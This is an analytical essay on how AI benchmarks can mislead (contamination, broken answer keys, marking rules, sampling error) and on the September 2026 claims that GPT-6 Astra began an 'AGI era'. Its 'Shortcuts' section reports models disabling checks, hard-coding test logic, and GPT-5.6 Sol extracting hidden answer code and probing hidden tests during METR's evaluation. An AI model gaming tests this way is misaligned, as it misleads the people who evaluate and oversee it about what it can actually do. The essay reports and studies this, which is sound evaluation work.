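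Outside research, the best-known test of professional work is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, with tasks such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals in the same field compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied in just under 48% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

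The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, came out a month after GDPval, and its results were very different. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and animation. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work in place of the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

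These figures are for models from 2025 and are a poor guide to how today's would do. Much of the gap between 48% and 2.5% in the same autumn comes from the projects, which were longer than GDPval's tasks and often called for videos or three-dimensional models instead of documents and spreadsheets. GDPval's tasks also come with a full brief, whereas much of a professional's work is finding out what the client wants.

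The marking rules differ too. One agent might produce brilliant work 60% of the time and unusable work otherwise, while another might always produce acceptable work that is slightly worse than an expert's.

| | Preferred to the expert's work, or tied | Acceptable to a client |
|---|---|---|
| Brilliant or unusable | 60% | 60% |
| Always slightly worse | 0% | 100% |

The first agent scores higher when its work is compared with an expert's, though most businesses would probably rather hire the second. If a client judges the work instead, the second agent scores higher, but the first gets no credit for exceeding what the client needed. Neither rule measures how much damage the unusable work would do.

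METR has compared automatic and human marking of the same work. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR took passing solutions by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 and showed them to maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions. In a smaller METR study from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of its solutions was ready to use without changes.

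Tests check only what the code does. Maintainers also want it to be readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project, because someone will have to change it later. METR allowed for maintainers being inconsistent and sometimes rejecting good human work. But the agents didn't get the feedback and chance to revise that a human contributor normally would. A rejected solution might need five minutes of tidying or a complete rewrite, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which.

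## Whether benchmarks measure what their names say

The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the solutions that SWE-bench Verified counts as correct, so a model's score there is not the share of real software problems it can fix. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, examined 445 language model benchmarks for this kind of mismatch, known as poor construct validity. Nearly every benchmark had a weakness in at least one area.

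### A review of 445 benchmarks

The team started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each, such as how its authors chose the tasks and scored the answers.

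| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| gave evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| chose at least some tasks because the data was easy to get | 39.3% |
| compared models with people | 32.4% |
| used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the papers gave a definition that researchers widely accept. These percentages are imprecise, because two experts who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

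Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability being tested, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, study models' errors, and justify the test's validity. The team applies these recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It does well on several points, including its clear definition and newly written questions, but it has no private questions and no analysis of errors. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but are less comfortable when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

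The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its coverage ends too early to include METR's task suite or ARC-AGI-3. It also gives equal weight to benchmarks that nobody uses and benchmarks that every company reports.

### Reasoning, knowledge and bias

If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A reasoning test and a knowledge test often ranked the models as similarly as two tests of the same ability did. A "reasoning" score may therefore add little information to a "knowledge" score.

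This doesn't prove that the two are the same ability, because Desai and colleagues didn't control for the general factor in models' scores.

The result for BBQ, a test of social bias, is easier to interpret. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Companies often publish BBQ as the only bias result for a new model, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had only become better at reading carefully.

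The marking method also mattered. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those with the same answer format tended to rank models more similarly than those on the same subject.

### Unrepresentative tasks

Test questions can differ from the work they are meant to represent in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that people can handle on paper. A good score on it wouldn't predict how well a model does with larger numbers.

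In software, the tasks may be too small. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 projects, all in Python. In the sample METR (2026) studied, the original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. The fixes in METR's smaller 2025 study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged over 500 lines.

METR's larger study also shows that scores depend heavily on the marking rule. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI solutions, along with human fixes that the projects had adopted, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR rescaled the results to count 68% acceptance as 100%. Even then, the agents scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. METR thinks better prompting could have fixed many of the problems.

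### Contamination

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes GPT-5 questioning three other models about the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's identification number.

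This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that helped them. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimated the effect by removing contaminated tasks and recalculating the ten best results. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8% of their original value, and those on Multi-SWE-bench by up to 55.9%. On tasks in SWE-bench Verified that take a person one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. Contamination may therefore inflate scores most on the hard tasks that people cite as evidence of new abilities.

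The most direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested base models, meaning models that have finished the main stage of training but not the later instruction training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the right answers, and copied a spelling mistake, "examble". It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

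The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. But this penalty assumes that the model could not have answered any leaked question without having seen it. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, with only 19.9% of the questions still able to earn marks. On those questions, its accuracy was

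$$\frac{17.2}{19.9} \approx 86\%,$$

compared with about 92% on the leaked ones. If the remaining questions were truly new to the model, leakage added only about 5 points to its score. They may not have been, since the check counts only near-exact copies. The inflation could be anywhere from about 5 points to 74.

A model that has seen an answer doesn't always copy it. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that passing solutions to its coding tasks shared roughly a third to a half of their added lines with the reference solutions, which makes word-for-word recall unlikely. A model could still have remembered the general approach.

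One remedy for contamination is to change familiar tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applied an existing set of modifications to 89 coding tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop may be because the changes made the tasks harder. Another remedy is to write new tasks and keep them private, as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) did with 76 of its 100. That prevents most contamination, but outsiders can't check the private tasks for mistakes.

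### Wrong answer keys

About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). A model therefore can't score much above 93% without reproducing those errors. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so the benchmark is saturated even though no model has reached 100%.

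Coding benchmarks have had worse problems. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions don't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

These faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If they were all impossible, a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A model that had seen the answers could pass some of them, so a pass on a faulty task can be a sign of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to a detail from a later version of the software.

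OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Leading models' scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. This can happen because some of the faulty tests check too little and accept incomplete work, so faulty tests can raise scores as well as lower them.

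### Shortcuts

An agent can also earn marks without doing the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) distinguishes two ways of doing this: finding a solution that shouldn't be available, such as a walkthrough on the internet, and exploiting a gap in the marking program. In CAISI's own evaluations, models disabled checks in the code and added logic that worked only for the tests.

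METR (2026) could not properly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June because the model cheated. Sol extracted hidden code containing the expected answer to one task, and used its early submissions on another to discover what the hidden tests were. R&D World reports that METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Sol's 50% time horizon |
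|---|---|
| as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| as missing data | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| as successes | over 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, because it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. The rate of cheating may also depend on how the test's instructions are worded, and not only on the model.

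### Sampling error

Even a fair test with no mistakes contains only some of the tasks it could have contained. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 independent tasks. The standard error, which measures how much such a score typically varies from one random set of tasks to another, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04.$$

If a model scores 80% on 100 randomly chosen tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors (7.8 points) on either side of the score, from roughly 72% to 88%. If testers repeated this with many random sets of 100 tasks, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true success rate on that kind of task. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tasks.

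Comparing two scores is harder still, because both are uncertain. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. If the two results came from separate samples of 500 tasks, the 6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would give a smaller margin, but that isn't possible with a leaderboard that lists only totals.

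The formula also assumes the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks were really 20 groups of five near-copies, the test would contain only about as much information as 20 tasks, and the interval would be about 62% to 98%. Running the same 100 tasks again averages out variation in the model's answers between runs but can't correct for an unlucky choice of tasks.

People can ignore an uncertainty interval even when testers publish one. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. That estimate helped create an impression that progress was speeding up. But as Lee points out, its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell at the time how much of the jump was real.

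### Ranking models with imperfect tests

A common reply is that a flawed test can still show which model is better. A kitchen scale that reads 10% too high will still show which of two bags of flour is heavier. Desai and colleagues' results support this for capabilities, since tests with different names and flaws tended to rank models similarly. Their findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. METR also says its study of maintainers is no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

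The reply is weaker when a flaw affects some models more than others. Contamination can do this, as ERNIE's fall from first to last suggests, though that ranking depends on a harsh penalty. Safety tests are also much less consistent than capability tests. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on different tests of refusal or bias were often barely related, and sometimes opposite. They think this may be because the tests cover different things, not because any one of them is badly made.

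Rankings of models with similar scores are also unreliable. Of the 95 SWE-bench tasks in METR's study, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found that GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Claude models' code.

A correct ranking also doesn't show how far apart the models are, or whether the best one is good enough for a given job. Nor can it settle claims that a model has reached human level or is AGI, because those claims are about an absolute standard.

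### From a score to a claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats validity as a property of the argument from a score to a claim. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a test is valid without saying what conclusion it is meant to support. A model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but it takes a much longer argument to conclude that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

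Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The table starts from a high GPQA score and extends their approach to a job done without supervision.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model answers questions like these | The questions cover the three sciences fairly, and the model does as well on new ones |
| The model can reason scientifically | Its score agrees with other tests of reasoning, holds up in other formats, and doesn't just reflect memory or factual knowledge |
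| The model can do a laboratory analyst's job unattended | It does well at the job itself, over many runs and in ordinary conditions, and its failures are rare and mild enough to accept |

Experts wrote the GPQA questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which supports the narrow claim. Salaudeen and colleagues find much less support for a claim about reasoning, because the original GPQA paper doesn't compare scores with other reasoning tests or separate reasoning from memorised facts.

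If GPQA scores reliably predicted how well models did an analyst's work, an employer could use them without knowing whether they measured "reasoning" or some other ability. But someone would have to check the prediction against real work, and the results from that work would then be better evidence than the GPQA score.

A controlled trial, in which some teams use the AI and others don't, can show whether the AI caused an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such a result may not carry over to other workplaces or later models. The result also wouldn't show that the AI could work unattended, unless the trial tested it without people.

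*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls a claim speculative if the evidence for even one kind of validity is insufficient, however strong the rest is. Salaudeen and colleagues say the standard of evidence should rise with the possible harm, so a claim about sorting emergency patients needs far more support than one about solving puzzles.

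### Checks for any claim

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a short guide for policymakers by members of the same team, reduces the framework to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Answering these usually requires asking more specific questions.

- Whose definition does the claim use? A model can be AGI under one definition and clearly not under another.
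- Which tasks did the model do? It matters whether they resemble the work in the claim, whether the model could have seen them before, and whether anyone has checked the answer key.
- Which harness and prompts did the testers use? When Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page announced better software and higher token limits in February 2026, it reported that scores had risen significantly as a result.
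- How many attempts did the model get, and at how many tasks? A success in one of ten attempts is a different result from ten successes in a row, and a score without an interval may hide a lot of noise.
- What is the human baseline? It could be the median professional, the best of three experts or nobody at all. The maintainers' 68% acceptance of human fixes shows that people may not score 100% either.
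- What do failures cost? An error rate of 5% may be fine for first drafts and unacceptable for payments.
- Who ran the test, and what did they leave out? According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened several SWE-bench tests for signs of memorisation and excluded the suspicious tasks from Opus 4.7's headline scores. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the company chose which tasks counted towards its own model's score.

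## The September 2026 claim that GPT-6 Astra began the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Their claim can therefore be checked only against definitions that others have proposed or that OpenAI has used at other times.

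### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman was more cautious than the headlines suggested. He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". On whether Astra marked the arrival, he said only "I think it might be about this model". He was less specific before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said AI would cross most people's threshold at around that time, maybe with the previous model, Astra or the next one.

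Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he chose this moment because he thought Astra's ability to operate a computer could mark the start of the era. Earlier agents mostly reached other software through connectors, which developers had to write separately for each program, and some programs had no interface to connect to. A model that reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any program a person can. His argument is about breadth, since such a model can attempt almost any job that people do at a computer but may still do many of them badly.

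OpenAI didn't make the claim as a company. Its official account listed benchmark results and avoided the term "AGI" (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

Huang didn't hedge, but he had also said "We've achieved AGI" in March, more than five months before Astra came out. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) covers the dispute that followed. He defined AGI then as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he didn't mention that standard in his September post, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Huang could still be right, but a supplier's praise for its customer's product is weak evidence.

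On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A person could accept that argument whether or not they called Astra AGI, so the essay is compatible with Huang's post, although The Next Web presents the two as opposite readings of the same model.

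### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft contract

Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. The company has also described AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Some coverage of the launch, including The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), used only the looser description.

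The charter's definition could in principle be tested by comparing an AI system with workers in many occupations, but the looser definition is much harder to test. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked "Which humans? Smarter at what?" in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She also objects to the charter's version, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. AI can itself change what counts. If software translates documents for almost nothing, translation becomes a smaller part of the work people pay for, and a system's skill at it counts for less under the definition.

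The term once had contractual consequences. Under OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, its main early backer, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to later technology. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Verification would also have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies replaced the trigger with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 and the payments until 2030, however capable OpenAI's models become.

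At the September briefing, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said much the same on a podcast. At the start of 2026, a formal declaration would still have gone to the panel, with a great deal of money at stake, but by September Brockman could say "we're there" without any contractual effect.

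### The launch scores

The table gives some of the results from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous best model, and Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's strongest at the time.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
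| OSWorld 2.0 | carry out tasks in ordinary desktop software | 72.6% | 65.7% | no score |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | complete technical tasks by typing commands | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | carry out business workflows across several applications | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | answer expert-written questions from many academic fields | 57.2% | no score | 65.0% |

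Astra is exceptional at mathematics. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best bound had stood at 246 for more than a decade until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240.

The results closest to office work are less impressive. Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench but still earned less than half the available marks. Its 72.6% on OSWorld includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks Astra finished, and the tasks came from a subset that works without internet access. On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra scored nearly eight points below Fable 5.1. OpenAI gave no score for Sol on that test, so it isn't clear whether Astra improved on it.

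Each figure is the model's best result at any reasoning effort setting, so it measures capability under favourable conditions. The most quoted launch result, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, also came from the more favourable of two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the other.

OpenAI published little about consistency. On SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. That second figure is a pass@4 result. The company didn't give pass^4, which requires all four attempts to succeed. If attempts at each task are independent, it could be as low as about

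$$0.88^4 \approx 60\%.$$

A company that wants to leave the model unattended needs to know the true figure.

OpenAI's score table also compares Astra only with other models, although most definitions of AGI compare machines with humans. TechRepublic noticed that the launch material left out GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Of OpenAI's tests, GDPval is closest to the charter's definition. The omission doesn't mean Astra scored badly, but it leaves the claim without its most relevant evidence.

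It is also hard to find a jump in general ability at Astra in particular. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Fable 5.1 65.7. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6 Astra* that Astra also trailed Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3. Anyone who thinks Astra is AGI and Sol isn't has to rely on abilities this index barely measures, such as Astra's skill with unfamiliar games or desktop software.

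### Older tests and a bet between two experts

A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Some of the older proposals are far from anything OpenAI reported. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, so Astra would need a robot body. In the robot student test, a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do, which is close to the standard in OpenAI's charter. For two of the tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test of originality, the comparison cites "prior GPT evidence" rather than a result for Astra.

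Achievements by OpenAI's other models can't fill these gaps. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society rightly concludes that Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems can do together.

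The comparison also includes a list of ten tasks from a bet that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Marcus and Brundage agree in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to a task with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

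| Task | Related evidence for Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | none at launch |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | high scores for finding passages in very long texts |
| Write engaging obituaries without invented facts | none at launch |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | praise from a legal software company |
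| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | coding benchmarks and a reported time horizon of about a working week |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | none at launch |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | none at launch |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | results on gaps between primes |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | formalised the Navier–Stokes proof |

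Most of this evidence is indirect. Finding a passage in a long text, for example, is much easier than understanding why a character lied. The last task has the best support, but one proof isn't enough, because success means converting all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

The list is also harder than a test of ordinary human ability. It rates four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert and four as at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system that completed the first six would still need two of the last four to pass. Roytburg describes the list as a way of making a well-educated adult's abilities concrete, but hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reasonably objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. Passing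 would therefore be good evidence for AGI, but failing would be only weak evidence against it.

### Astra under each definition

| Definition of AGI | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: can do a wide range of things it wasn't directly trained to do | yes | so did the language models of 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 1: at least as good as an unskilled person on most cognitive tasks | yes | so did the chatbots of 2023 |
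| Morris and colleagues, Level 2: at least as good as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | untested | nobody has compared Astra with skilled adults across enough tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's abilities in ten domains | untested, probably not | long-term memory |
| ARC Prize: can learn any skill people can, just as efficiently | untested beyond small games | ARC-AGI-3 covers one kind of learning |
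| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous and better than people at most economically valuable work | untested, probably not | no broad comparison with workers |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | untested | the judges haven't ruled |
| Huang in March: can create a $1 billion company | no | nobody has shown an AI system doing it |

Earlier models had already met the definitions of AGI that Astra clearly meets. Astra either has not been tested against the stricter definitions, which might separate it from its predecessors, or does not meet them. Even people who think AGI exists therefore have little reason to say that it began on 3 September.

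ARC Prize's definition comes closest to supplying one, since Astra learned new games with fewer moves than the human baseline on almost every level. But ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, and repeated for Astra, that a saturated benchmark wouldn't be proof of AGI. The same caveat applies to GPT-6.2's 100% score in November.

OpenAI's charter would require the system to outperform people at *most* valuable work, much of which is physical, so a small lead in some office tasks wouldn't be enough. Astra would be more likely to qualify if the definition covered only work done at a computer, but the charter doesn't say this. A convincing test would compare Astra's work with that of professionals in many occupations, without telling the judges which was which, and would account for the damage caused by Astra's worst mistakes.

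Limits on Astra's independence also make it harder for outsiders to find out how "autonomous" it could be. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can make routine assumptions by itself but waits for the user before consequential decisions. Brockman told Stratechery that people should keep oversight and control of AI forever. A developer can impose such limits on a system that would work well without them, so they don't count against Astra's ability.

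Brockman's view conflicts most directly with the ten-domain definition on memory. Astra can keep notes in Codex during a long task and search earlier parts of the work. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system stores what it learns in its weights or in a scratchpad, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the scratchpad a workaround for a missing ability.

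### The argument that general intelligence is already here

The best-known academic case that AGI has already arrived predates Astra by seven months. In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems are already generally intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the passage.

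They argue that people should judge machines in the way they judge one another. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head or tests every ability before accepting that the colleague is intelligent. People infer it from what the colleague says and does, and they become more confident as the evidence gets stronger. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use:

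- The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, about the level of a Turing test.
- The expert tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that leading language models had already reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because few people could meet it and nobody concludes that everyone else lacks general intelligence. They also argue that many features of human thought aren't necessary for intelligence.

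This argument is strongest against critics who hold machines to a stricter standard than people. A historian who can't do calculus still has general intelligence, so being bad at one subject shouldn't disqualify a model. The argument is weaker where it relies on the same evidence meaning the same thing for a model as for a person. A person who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember yesterday's conversation and learn a new job, but a model with the same medal may not be able to do either, because its abilities are much more uneven.

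Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues instead that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities. In people, language is a separate faculty, since brain damage can take it away but leave mathematics or chess intact. He told Musser that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. A model can also use other software for tasks it does poorly. His argument explains why training on text produced such broad systems, though a broad system can still perform poorly.

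If Chen and colleagues or Agüera y Arcas are right, AGI already existed when OpenAI released Astra. Their arguments support Brockman's claim that "we're there" but not the claim that Astra began the AGI era.

### Arguments against

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the *Nature* comment in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility, which they consider the historical core of the idea of AGI. The gap between models' scores on automatic tests and people's judgments of the same work gives this objection some support. It would be more persuasive with an agreed measure of flexibility, because without one critics can dismiss each new success as another benchmark.

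Other critics object to the comparison itself. They argue that people have to infer human intelligence from behaviour because they don't fully understand how the mind works, whereas engineers know that training optimises a language model to predict tokens. But knowing how developers trained a system doesn't settle what it learned. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but they can also do number theory.

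Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a few such failures would count against calling Astra AGI only if the definition requires matching people at everything, rather than at most cognitive tasks.

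Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". One anecdote about an older model is little evidence about Astra, but it shows how a task can count as a success in a capability test and still save the user no time.

Two early AGI researchers were also unconvinced. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would learn much better. This is a demanding standard for learning efficiency, which people fail by definition. An employer would have no reason to care how much a system had read if it did the job well. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself,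 but faster. He also thought it lacked a creative spark. His first remark sounds almost like a concession under the standard he and Shane Legg once used for AGI, which was a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Many people would also fall short of the creativity he expected from Astra.

Halperin also proposes looking at interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up real rates (interest rates after inflation). His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to produce growth of 10% a year, real rates should be close to 10%, but they were far below that after Astra's release. Halperin also cites a paper in which Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by an average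 of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases.

Interest rates are a better test of the grander economic predictions than of whether Astra is AGI. Investors could be wrong, or they could expect businesses to take many years to adopt such a system. They might also accept the broadest definitions of AGI and see no reason to change their forecasts, since a machine can be general without being good enough to replace many workers.
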